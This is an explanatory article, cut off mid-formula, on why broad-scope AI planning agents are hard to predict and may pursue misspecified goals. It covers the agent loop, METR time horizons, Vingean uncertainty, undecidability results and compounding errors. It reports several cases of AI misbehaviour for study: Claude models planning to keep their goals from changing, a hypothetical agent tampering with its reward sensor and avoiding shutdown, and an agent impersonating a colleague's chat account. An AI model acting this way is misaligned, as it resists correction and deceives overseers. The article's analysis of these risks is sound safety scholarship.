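# Safe deployment of broad-scope AI planning agents: unpredictability, misspecified goals and catastrophic risk

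## What a broad-scope planning agent is

A planning agent is an AI system that chooses actions by estimating their consequences and scoring them against a goal. It has a broad scope when it can combine many subjects and kinds of action in one plan, such as writing software, sending messages, spending money and persuading people. AI safety researchers worried about broad-scope planners well before anyone could build one. People find it hard to foresee what a capable planner will do. If they have also specified its goal badly, so that the best way to achieve it differs from what they meant, an unforeseen plan can be harmful. The most extreme concern is global catastrophic risk, the risk of serious harm worldwide, up to human extinction.

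Companies sell agents that work at computers for hours, and some agents overstepped their operators' instructions in 2026. Developers now face the practical question of what to establish before releasing an agent.

### The agent loop

An agent in this sense repeats four steps. It lists the actions open to it, predicts with a model of the world what each would lead to, scores the predicted outcomes, and takes the action with the best score or one close to it. Write *a* for an action, *s* for an outcome, p(s | a) for the probability that the world model gives to the outcome if the agent takes the action, and U for the scoring rule. The choice is then

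a* = argmaxₐ Σₛ p(s | a) · U(s)

For each action, the agent multiplies the score of every possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the largest total.

Suppose a woman uses a navigation app to get to the airport by seven in the morning. The app's actions are routes. It finds three, and its traffic model predicts they will take 42, 50 and 65 minutes. It picks the first because its scoring rule favours an early arrival. If a lorry then blocks the motorway, the app runs the loop again and picks the second. Even with a much better traffic model, the app would still only produce routes.

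Now suppose the same task goes to an assistant with access to her email, calendar, bank card and telephone. Besides the routes, it can consider a taxi, a hotel beside the terminal the night before, a later flight, or a message to her employer moving the call that would have delayed her. Its world model has to cover much more, including hotel prices and how her employer might react. If the scoring rule still contains only her arrival time, it will rank highly some plans she would hate, such as telling her employer she is ill or buying seats on four flights to be safe. The assistant uses the same loop as the app, but its scoring rule also has to be right about money, honesty and her job, which could be left out without harm when routes were the only options.

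PlaNet, a 2018 agent used as an example in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), implements the loop directly and learns each part of it from experience. One learned model infers the current state from past observations and actions. A transition model, p(sₜ | sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁), predicts the next state after an action, and a reward model, p(rₜ | sₜ), predicts the reward in that state. At every time step, PlaNet generates many candidate action sequences, runs each one through the transition model, adds up the predicted rewards, and uses the totals to refine the candidates.

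Most current systems have no such separate parts. A large language model is a single network with no component labelled "goal". Ngo and colleagues therefore define planning by what a system does, and say that it plans towards a goal if it consistently selects behaviours by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. A network could do this implicitly, in its weights. They considered it an open question how far existing networks do so, but they point to suggestive cases. For example, some networks that learned a simple car-racing game from reward alone also learned to predict the results of their own actions. A programmer can also put the planning loop outside the network. AutoGPT, a program from 2023, had a chat model such as GPT-4 write out goals, plans and next actions as text, and turned that text into real actions.

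Agency in this sense comes in degrees. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2023) grades it by how much people leave unspecified about how to reach the goal, how directly the system affects the world without a person in between, how strongly its behaviour serves a goal, and how far ahead it plans. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, 2025) uses autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Long-term planning is a separate criterion only in the first paper, and generality only in the second. The safety worry is about systems with a good deal of both long-term planning and generality.

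### Scope and horizon

An agent's scope is the range of actions and subject areas it can draw on when it plans. Its horizon is how far ahead it considers consequences, measured in steps or in time. A chess program may look dozens of moves ahead, but it can only make chess moves. A reservoir controller may plan a year of water releases in twelve monthly steps, with one valve to open or close. Both have a very narrow scope and a long horizon, the first in steps and the second in time. A customer-service assistant that can issue refunds, rebook travel and write to anyone has a broad scope, but its horizon is short if it picks each reply only for the rating the customer will give at the end of the chat.

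A system can also have broad knowledge without agency. One that answers questions on every subject, but does not choose its answers for the effects they would have, does hardly any planning.

Widening an agent's scope and lengthening its horizon can each produce more possible plans than anyone could read through. With *b* options at each step and *h* steps, there are bʰ possible plans. Ten options over five steps make 100,000 plans, and either raising the options to a hundred or doubling the steps makes ten billion.

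Ngo and colleagues combine the two in their term "broadly-scoped goals", meaning goals that extend far into the future, cover much of the world or many kinds of work, or still apply in unprecedented conditions. They expect capable systems to acquire such goals even if developers train them on narrower ones, because what a network learns tends to generalise to new conditions. Their main example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English and that then followed instructions in French. They also argue that training may favour simpler rules, and "follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions up to a particular time step". A developer may also train a system directly on long, open-ended work, such as running an organisation, in which case the system can learn a broad goal without having to generalise from a narrower one.

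The French example concerns generalization across languages, so it is weak evidence about generalization to plans spanning decades. Networks that solved longer algorithmic problems after training on short ones are more relevant. A 2024 experiment, which Ngo and colleagues added in a later revision, is more relevant still. In it, some of Anthropic's Claude models planned explicitly beyond the end of their current episode to keep their goals from changing. Planning horizons can therefore extend beyond what the training task required, but these cases don't show how often or how far.

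In a 2024 policy article in *Science*, Michael Cohen and colleagues used the term "long-term planning agent" for the extreme of this scale. Here it means an agent that plans over long horizons more effectively than people do. A chess program does this within chess. The worry is about an agent that would do it across business, politics and research, where it would also plan around other people's plans.

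### The worry as Open Philanthropy stated it

*Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short 2015 investigation by Open Philanthropy, explicitly lists scope and agency together as conditions for losing control. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, was deciding whether to fund work on the subject. It started from *Superintelligence* (2014), in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that AI might pass quickly from human level to far beyond it, creating an extremely powerful agent whose objectives conflict with human interests. An agent with an innocuous-looking goal might seek vast resources, including ones that people need, to reach that goal more fully. On this account, the danger comes from the agent's intense pursuit of the precise but flawed goal that people programmed, and would exist even if the agent understood them correctly.

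Open Philanthropy called the argument "highly speculative" but gave reasons to take it seriously. Humans came to dominate other species after their intelligence had changed for only a short time on the scale of evolution, so a modest further difference might matter a great deal. Machines may also think and learn too fast for people to manage them by trial and error. Finally, engineers can establish that a bridge is safe because they know its properties well and it faces a limited range of circumstances, but it was unclear how anyone would do the same for a highly capable agent that operates in a wide variety of them.

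In listing their doubts, Open Philanthropy's investigators wrote that an agent could probably escape human control only if it were "extremely broad-scope", able to weigh many kinds of action and reason about many fields. Developers might instead build a narrower system that reads scientific papers and proposes experiments but has no ability in strategy, persuasion or hacking. Such systems might change the world so much that the risks would look quite different by the time anything broader arrived. Losing control would also seem to require that the system work as an agent, following the four-step loop Open Philanthropy described, and AI tools that are not agents might come first.

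The list also includes broader doubts. An agent with superior intelligence and a bad goal might not become dominant if intelligence much above the human level brought limited benefits, though the investigators thought this unlikely. An agent might satisfy its scoring rule by tampering with its own reward and leave the world alone. Progress might also be slow, as it was in chess, where programs took decades to go from the level of strong players to beating everyone. Open Philanthropy still favoured preparing because it considered the risk plausible and the stakes extremely large.

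A year later, Holden Karnofsky's post *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* argued that the subject should be a priority. He expected AI's effects to be mostly good, and saw at least a 10% chance that AI as consequential as the industrial revolution would be developed within twenty years. Besides misuse by people, he described "accident risks". He wrote that as goal-directed systems become more capable, they will probably pursue their goals in "increasingly effective, unexpected, and hard-to-understand ways". Some of this behaviour could be harmful, because the formal goal differs from the intended one or because the system fails to notice that its circumstances have changed. Supervisors might not catch it, since a bad plan can look much like a clever one, and the problem might appear only in complicated real situations, not in testing.

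Karnofsky also gave an example that illustrates the role of scope. An AI system from DeepMind learned to play Atari video games by maximising the score, and it played many of them very well. Its only actions were presses on a game controller. A much better learner with the same kind of objective and the freedom to act outside the game could formally solve the problem its designers set by altering the sensor that reports the score so that it always shows the maximum, and then avoiding being switched off.

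He thought the risks did not apply to the systems of 2016. He found a globally catastrophic accident plausible only with certain kinds of AI, and his rough impression was that its overall likelihood was not high, given that people would take precautions. He had encountered very large differences of opinion about this likelihood and could imagine changing his own mind within the year.

One of these doubts has since been tested. People did have broad tools, in the form of language models that could discuss almost anything, before they had agents that could do much. But the interval gave less protection than one might have hoped, because turning a tool into an agent turned out to be a small step. When METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, tests a model as an agent, it takes a model that already has the knowledge and connects it to a scaffold, a program that gives the model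 tools and manages the loop.

### How near current systems are

The best-known measure of how much work an agent can complete is the "50%-task-completion time horizon", which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed at METR. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Despite the name, it differs from the planning horizon defined above.

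METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each. An AI agent then attempts every task six times. METR's staff fit a logistic curve to the results, which one can write as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

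where *t* is the human time for the task and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. At t = H the formula gives one half, so H is the 50% time horizon.

When METR first published the trend in March 2025, H for the best models had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Growth has since sped up to a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that pace, H would grow eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the earlier pace. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), reports that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

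The exact time horizons are less reliable than the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The estimates are weakest for long tasks. In the task suite that METR (2026) introduced in January, only five of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. The November update added far longer tasks, which leaves more room to measure the newest models, but human times remain a source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, carried the uncertainty in those times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either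 direction. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given its harder tasks to stronger professionals, which might also affect the doubling time.

Equal multiples of human time are also not equal steps in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the early growth in time horizons therefore took less improvement in ability than the recent growth did.

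A figure such as the 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is the amount of human labour the AI can replace at even odds, not the time it can work alone. One of the measure's main creators explained this distinction in a note that METR (2026) published in January. The AI usually finishes much faster than the person would. The figure is not a planning horizon either. An agent may complete a 12-hour programming task without giving any weight to what happens next month, and another agent with a far lower score might be pursuing a goal years away.

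Success is also uneven across tasks at the 50% horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks near that length, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. As METR pointed out, some jobs are worth delegating only at a success rate of 98% or more, and the suite had too few tasks to estimate a horizon at 99%.

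The measure is least informative about scope. The tasks are mostly self-contained work in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they need little of the background knowledge that a long-standing employee has. METR reported in January that horizons were similar in mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. The November update included some work that calls for judgement, and models did much worse on it. Newsroom America, citing *MIT Technology Review*, describes two of these results. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Training by trial and reward works best where a computer can check the answer, which is harder to arrange for choosing a research direction.

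Current agents therefore only partly meet the 2015 description. They run the loop, and they can take a far wider range of actions through a computer than a navigation app or an Atari player could. Their skill varies across that range and is greatest in programming and computer security, two of the fields in which Open Philanthropy thought superhuman ability might let an agent increase its power.

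## Why a strong planner's actions are hard to predict

When an agent is better at a task than the people supervising it, as some agents now are at programming, those people cannot work out its next step by asking what they would do themselves. For example, IBM's chess program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match in 1997. A programmer who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves in his head could have beaten Kasparov too, by playing those moves. None of its programmers played nearly that well, so none of them could have predicted all its moves.

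*Vingean uncertainty*, an article on Arbital, a website about AI alignment theory, concludes that Deep Blue's programmers had to give up the ability to predict its moves when they made it superhuman at chess, though they still knew it would try to win. As the program improved, they could be less sure of its moves but more sure of the result. Vingean uncertainty means being unsure which actions a more capable agent will take while being fairly sure it will reach its goal. The term comes from the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who once attempted a story about a human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, telling Vinge that nobody could write such a story.

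### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a visitor to an unfamiliar city whose friend, a local, drives her to the airport. She has no idea which way he will go at each junction, but she is confident that they will arrive. She would be just as confident if he lived on the other side of the city and made completely different turns. She can predict the destination because she believes he wants her to catch the flight, knows the roads and plans well enough to get there.

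With an AI agent, any of these beliefs may be false. If the friend has misheard and is driving to the railway station, her confidence is misplaced, and she may not realize it from the first few turns. Even if he has the right destination, she can predict only that he will arrive. She can't tell whether he will speed or jump a red light unless she knows what else he cares about. People can therefore be confident in the outcome only as far as they know the agent's goal.

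Yudkowsky also asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than an ordinary grandmaster when we can't predict either player's moves. An amateur shown a position would guess the same move for both players, the best one the amateur can find. The belief changes only the amateur's prediction of the result, and a draw or a loss for Kasparov would be evidence against it.

A reader of the post objected that a pinball's path is as hard to calculate as Kasparov's moves and its end as certain as his win, though nobody considers gravity intelligent. Another reader answered that the cases differ in what can be worked out from probabilities. Knowing how likely the ball is to bounce left or right at every pin is enough to predict that it will end up at the bottom, but predicting Kasparov's win from a probability for each of his moves also requires knowing that he is trying to win.

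Arbital makes the same point with an imaginary program, RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, its human opponent assigns a probability to every legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and he has no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, he could give each 5%. RandomBlue draws its move at random from his probabilities. He therefore assigns the same probabilities to either program's next move, but he expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

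He should also draw opposite conclusions from an unlikely move. If RandomBlue plays a move to which he gave 1%, chance has probably landed on a bad move, and he can expect to win sooner. If Deep Blue plays it, he is probably in more trouble than he thought. Deep Blue chooses a move *z* only if

EU(z) > EU(y) for every other legal move y

where EU is its estimate of the chance of winning. A move that looked poor to the opponent must therefore have come out ahead of all the moves that looked good to him, and the likeliest reason is that Deep Blue's search found something he missed.

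Yudkowsky had drawn this contrast a day before the airport example, in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008), where he wrote that the unpredictability of intelligence is "not at all like noise or randomness". The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy proposes a way to measure the difference. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, uses Bayesian surprise, the amount by which an observation changes the observer's beliefs:

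S(D) = Σₘ P(m | D) · log( P(m | D) / P(m) )

Here *D* is the observation and the sum runs over the hypotheses *m* that the observer considers. Someone who knows that a die is fair can't predict the roll, but seeing it doesn't change their beliefs about the die, so S is zero. An odd move by Deep Blue changes the opponent's beliefs about the position, so S is positive. Yampolskiy also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence between the agent and the person predicting it. He gives no evidence that the relationship is proportional, and the friend in the car is hard to predict even though he is no smarter than his passenger.

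Another reader of Yudkowsky's post thought this was unremarkable because every control system works the same way. A thermostat set to 20°C makes the temperature predictable, but when it switches the heating on depends on the weather and the number of guests. The comparison is fair, but the thermostat is hard to predict only because people lack this information; with it, they could work out when the heating would come on. In chess, all the information is on the board, and the amateur still can't work out the move. An agent that handles a company's correspondence is unpredictable for both reasons. Nobody knows which emails will arrive tomorrow, and its supervisor might not be able to work out its reply even after reading them.

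### Yampolskiy's proof, step by step

Yampolskiy turns the chess argument into a general proof. By unpredictability he means that people cannot "precisely and consistently predict" an intelligent system's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. That person can then make the same decisions.
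3. Anyone who can make the same decisions is as intelligent as the superintelligence.
4. By definition, a superintelligence is more intelligent than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof rules out complete and exact prediction but is compatible with a great deal of partial prediction, because the contradiction arises only from supposing that someone can predict all of the system's decisions. A beginner can predict a grandmaster's move when only one is legal, or when the grandmaster can take a queen for nothing. Similarly, someone who could predict nine in ten of a superintelligence's decisions might still be far less intelligent than it is.

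The inference that anyone who can predict a decision could also make it ignores time and tools. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* is more careful, and says that the programmer of a superhuman chess program can't predict its exact moves "without machine aid". A reader still asked whether a person could do all of Deep Blue's calculations by hand on paper. In principle a person could. But Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, so someone who managed one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce a single second of its thinking. They would predict the move correctly, but far too slowly to use it in a game.

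A practical way to predict a chess program's move is to run a second copy of the program. If the program contains no random element, its developer can give the copy the same position and see what the original will do, without being any better at chess. This is harder with an agent, because the copy would need the same emails, prices and replies from other people that the original will receive. That is one reason why testing before release has limits.

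A person may also be able to predict decisions that they couldn't have made on their own. Someone who reads an agent's written plan knows what it is about to do, provided that the agent follows the plan, even though they might never have come up with the plan themselves. Their accurate prediction is evidence that they have access to the agent, but little evidence of their intelligence.

The definition of superintelligence makes the last step true but limits the result to systems that are smarter than every person. Current agents are far stronger in some fields than in others. The original chess argument is more useful for them because it only requires that the agent be better than its supervisor at the given task. The task must also be complex enough for the agent to outperform the supervisor. Anyone who knows the basic strategies can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so no program can play it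 better than they can. *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) gives a fixed tic-tac-toe program as an easy case, which people can verify from its source code and fully control.

He also accepts that people can do better than chance at predicting more advanced systems. His 2019 paper cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change according to simple rules. For some of these, no method finds the exact future state faster than running the rules, but a description that ignores small-scale detail can still be predictable. People can also rule out some outcomes. However clever an agent is, it presumably won't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. The physicist Michael Nielsen suggested using the laws of physics in this way to narrow down what a world with very advanced AI could look like.

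People can also predict consequences by choosing the design. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, whom Yampolskiy quotes, wrote that one may be able to select among possible consequences by selecting among possible designs. As Arbital explains, whoever approves a more capable agent must do so without knowing its exact actions, so any guarantee has to hold for whatever actions it takes. Suppose an agent can pay only with a card that the bank limits to $200 in total. Its owner doesn't know what it will buy, but she knows that

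for every set of purchases the agent can make with the card, total cost ≤ $200

She reaches this conclusion from the design of the card, without listing a single purchase.

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability will forever make "100% safe AI an impossibility", though people can still aim for safer AI. The proof alone would establish this impossibility only if safety required foreseeing every action, but the card prevents one kind of harm without that foresight. His concern about side effects is stronger. He writes that many paths lead to any desirable state of the world and that most of them are unsafe. An agent doesn't choose among the paths at random, so their number matters less than whether the agent's goal accounts for damage along the way. Still, someone who can predict only the final state can't be sure the agent will avoid that damage.

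### What undecidability adds

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) applies stricter impossibility results from computability theory to AI. It starts from the halting problem, the problem of determining whether a program will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this for every program and every input.

Alfonseca and colleagues imagine a program that runs another program *T* on an input *I* and then, if *T* halts, runs a routine that harms people. This program does harm exactly when *T* halts, so a procedure that could determine whether any given program will harm people would also solve the halting problem. No such procedure exists, because the halting problem is unsolvable. Rice's theorem of 1953 generalises this result. It states that no procedure can decide, for all programs, whether their behaviour has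 a given property, if some programs have the property and others lack it.

Someone deploying an agent needs to assess only that program, so they don't need a procedure that works for every program. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge made this objection in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers have proved that a particular operating system is correctly implemented.

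Alfonseca and colleagues try to close this gap by assuming that a superintelligence must be able to run any program, on input as complex as the state of the world. CSER replied that designers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also run any program in principle, and nobody concludes from this that people are unpredictable in principle.

The theorem also depends on programs being able to run forever. We can find out whether a program does a certain thing within its first hour on a given input by running it in isolation for an hour. So the undecidability results give a reason not to wait for a universal safety checker, but they add little else to the chess argument. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves allow for approximate checks, whose error rate can be made as small as one likes but never zero.

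Their remarks on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software behaves as specified, matter more in practice. Engineers have applied it to restricted programs with restricted inputs, for instance in train scheduling. An agent that responds to the whole state of the world is far outside that class. CSER agreed that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and considered this a great potential source of risk. Turing wrote in 1950 that "machines take me by surprise with great frequency", mostly, he said, because he had not done enough calculation.

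### Too many plans to read

The amount of calculation needed depends partly on the number of possible plans. With ten options at each step, there are 100,000 possible five-step plans, and a supervisor who spent one minute on each would need about 42 working weeks. There are 10²⁰ possible 20-step plans, and a computer that checked a million of them every second would need about three million years.

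A wider scope that offered a hundred options at each step would raise the 20-step count to 10⁴⁰. These figures leave out other people's reactions. If people could react in three ways to each of ten actions available at every step, there would be 30²⁰ possible courses of events over 20 steps, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹.

In another respect, the counts exaggerate the problem. Many plans are trivial variations on one another, and a supervisor can exclude a whole class without reading each plan in it. If she forbids one of the ten options at every step, 9²⁰ of the 10²⁰ twenty-step plans remain, or about 12%. The same rule leaves 59% of five-step plans. A single prohibition therefore removes a larger share of long plans than of short ones, but the remaining long plans are still too many for anyone to examine.

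A supervisor's prediction errors also compound over a long plan. If she predicts each step correctly 90% of the time and her errors are independent, she will foresee an entire 40-step plan only about 1.5% of the time (0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 0.015). The agent's own mistakes can also accumulate over a long task, adding to the supervisor's errors.

A broad scope also makes an agent's plans harder to predict. One person can know a single field well enough to anticipate most sensible moves in it, but a plan may draw on tax law, network security and the habits of a company's suppliers, and very few people know all three. Specialists in each field could fail to anticipate such a plan even if each knew more about their own subject than the agent did.

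It can also be hard to identify all of an agent's options. The rules of tic-tac-toe allow a choice of at most nine squares, but the computer playing it is part of a much more complicated world. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* claims that people can foresee perfect play, but qualifies this with a deliberately absurd example in which the program uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent.

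### Why a wide search finds unlisted plans

Planners don't consider options in the order in which they would occur to a person. They keep whichever candidate scores best. Suppose a supervisor writes down the 50 plans she thinks an agent might adopt, and the agent's search covers these and many others, *n* in all. If her plans are on average no better or worse than the rest, the chance that the winner is on her list is

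P(winner on the list) = 50 / n

This gives 5% for a search of 1,000 candidates and 0.05% for one of 100,000.

People tend to think of good plans first, so the plans on her list are probably better than most. Suppose the scores of all the other plans follow a bell curve, and hers follow the same curve shifted up by two standard deviations. The best of her 50 plans will then score on average about 4.2 standard deviations above the typical unlisted plan. On the same scale, the best of 1,000 unlisted plans will average about 3.2, the best of 10,000 about 3.9, and the best of 100,000 about 4.4. Her list is therefore a good guide to what a small search will find, but becomes a poor one as the search grows.

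These numbers are only an illustration, and real scores needn't follow a bell curve. If people already know every good plan, as in tic-tac-toe, a wider search finds nothing new. In most practical work, though, nobody has reason to believe that people have already thought of the best available plan.

This calculation doesn't require the agent to be more intelligent than its supervisor. Cognitive uncontainability is the broader term for when people can't conceive of all the strategies an agent might use. Superior intelligence is the usual cause, but Arbital points out that a less competent system can also be uncontainable if it searches a part of a rich domain that people find hard to explore.

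Digital evolution supplies many examples. These programs make random changes to a population of candidate designs, score the results and keep the best. They don't plan or understand the task. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of such programs. In one case, researchers wanted a simulated six-legged robot to walk with its feet touching the ground as little as possible, and they assumed that some contact was necessary. The program found a way for the robot to walk upside down on its elbows. In another, students evolved programs to play a version of tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One program began winning by placing its marks so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed while trying to represent the board. Arbital's story about the bystander is far-fetched, but this program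 did win by affecting its opponents' computers.

Researchers understood both tricks as soon as they saw them. Arbital reserves the term "strong" uncontainability for strategies that people would fail to recognise as successful even if they saw them in advance, because the strategies depend on facts people don't know. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house might have understood a scheme for running river water over its surfaces, but not a drawing of an air conditioner. Reviewing a plan before the agent acts can therefore catch a bad plan that supervisors hadn't thought of, but it gives much less protection against one whose effects they can't work out.

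In March 2016, expert spectators had trouble judging a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, even after they had seen it. AlphaGo was playing its second game against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. Its 37th move was so unusual that commentators at first suspected a mistake, which would have been a reasonable conclusion if RandomBlue had been playing. AlphaGo's own model of human play put the chance of a person choosing the move at about one in 10,000. Its search nevertheless rated the move highly, and AlphaGo won the game.

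People retell such cases because they are surprising, so the cases can't show how common surprises are. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) reports rates for a program that composes chess puzzles. When researchers trained it only to imitate existing puzzles, 0.22% of its output counted as counter-intuitive. They then rewarded it using statistics from a chess engine's search, and the share rose to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% in a dataset of existing puzzles. Human experts also rated a selection of its puzzles as more creative than composed puzzles from books. The reward explicitly favoured counter-intuitive puzzles, so the increase shows that optimization can produce surprises when it is set up to do so, but it doesn't show how often they arise when nobody is looking for them.

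### Checking a proof and checking a plan

An unforeseeable plan is harmless if people can reliably check it before using it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI. Nobody could have predicted the proof's steps without already having a proof, and nobody had found one in the 167 years since the conjecture was made.

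Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument, instead of publishing a conventional paper. That is probably more Lean than people have ever written in total, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The proof took up more than 250,000 pages, according to *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Harrison Dupré, 2026).

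A day later the people who maintain Lean and Mathlib, its library of formal mathematics, certified the proof as correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives their reasons. Experts had vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly the one in Mathlib. The proof also passed several checkers that different people had written in different programming languages.

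Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran his own checks, which he describes in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). All 175,187 modules compiled, and one independent checker processed the complete proof in under 28 minutes.

None of this required anyone to understand the argument. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) points out that the checks show the code proves the statement but don't explain the proof. He also reports that another proposed proof, a 940-page draft written by a person in ordinary mathematical prose, appeared the same day. Readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours.

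Alpöge's success followed an attempt in which even the result was hard to predict. In August, Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to work on the Riemann hypothesis and got a different theorem, an "unintended byproduct". Under Vingean uncertainty, people can be confident about the outcome only when the agent is strong enough for its task, and in that attempt Claude was not. The unexpected theorem did no damage, and Claude helped a staff member produce a Lean version that people could check.

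Mathlib contains an exact statement of the Riemann hypothesis, and the experts who vetted it only had to check that it matched what mathematicians mean. A supervisor has no comparable statement of the goal for an agent that runs a business, because nobody knows how to write "run the company well and don't harm anyone" with that precision. A checker could confirm that a plan met a written condition, such as a profit target, and the plan might still be terrible.

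The correctness of each step in a proof also depends only on definitions and earlier steps, which don't change during the check. But whether an agent should threaten to drop a supplier depends on how the supplier will react, what competitors will do, and perhaps on a shortage two years later. To check that decision in advance, people would need a model of all these things, and any mistake in the model could let a bad plan pass.

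Mathematicians could take their time checking the proof because it had no effect in the meantime. If they had found a wrong step, they would have discarded the file. Many consequences of a business decision appear only after the agent has acted, and some are permanent, such as a competitor having read a confidential document.

People can still check parts of an agent's work beforehand, for example by testing a program before installing it or having a bank refuse payments above a limit. But each check covers only what somebody thought to specify. Even with the Riemann proof, the checkers examined only the finished 17 million lines, which would have passed no matter what Claude had done on Anthropic's computers while looking for them.

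## Random failure and purposeful failure over long tasks

When an agent does something odd, its supervisor has to judge whether it has found a good plan that she missed or is confused. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was, copy the code and start a server. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator. It renamed the account it was using "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run as a whole makes confusion far more likely than the deliberate impersonation that someone who saw only the renaming might have suspected.

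The longer the task, the more chances an agent has to get confused.

### How small errors add up

Suppose a task has *N* steps, the agent gets each one right with probability *p*, its errors are independent, and any error ruins the task. Then

P(success) = pᴺ

If the agent has a 99% chance of succeeding at each step, it completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it completes the task about 90% of the time.

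Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to find the number of steps at which success falls to a chosen level *s*:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For an even chance of success, this gives 69 steps at 99% reliability per step and 693 at 99.9%. The improvement is less than one percentage point and would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer.

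They also tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave language models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers. At each turn, a model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total, so the task required no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, completed 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time, and the models' error rates rose as the runs went on.

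To find out why accuracy falls over a long task, Sinha and colleagues edited the history given to a model so that a chosen share of the totals in it were wrong. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was somewhat lower at turn 100 than at the start. Adding errors lowered it further, and larger models were no less affected. Models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected by the added errors, and one of them, GPT-5, could carry out more than 2,100 steps in a single turn.

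Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied the constant-error idea to METR's time horizons. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time, it has a half-life, like a radioactive isotope. It succeeds on half the tasks at its 50% horizon and on a quarter of those twice as long. He withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a curve in which the failure rate can change. One can write it as

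P(success) = 2^(−(t/H)ᵏ)

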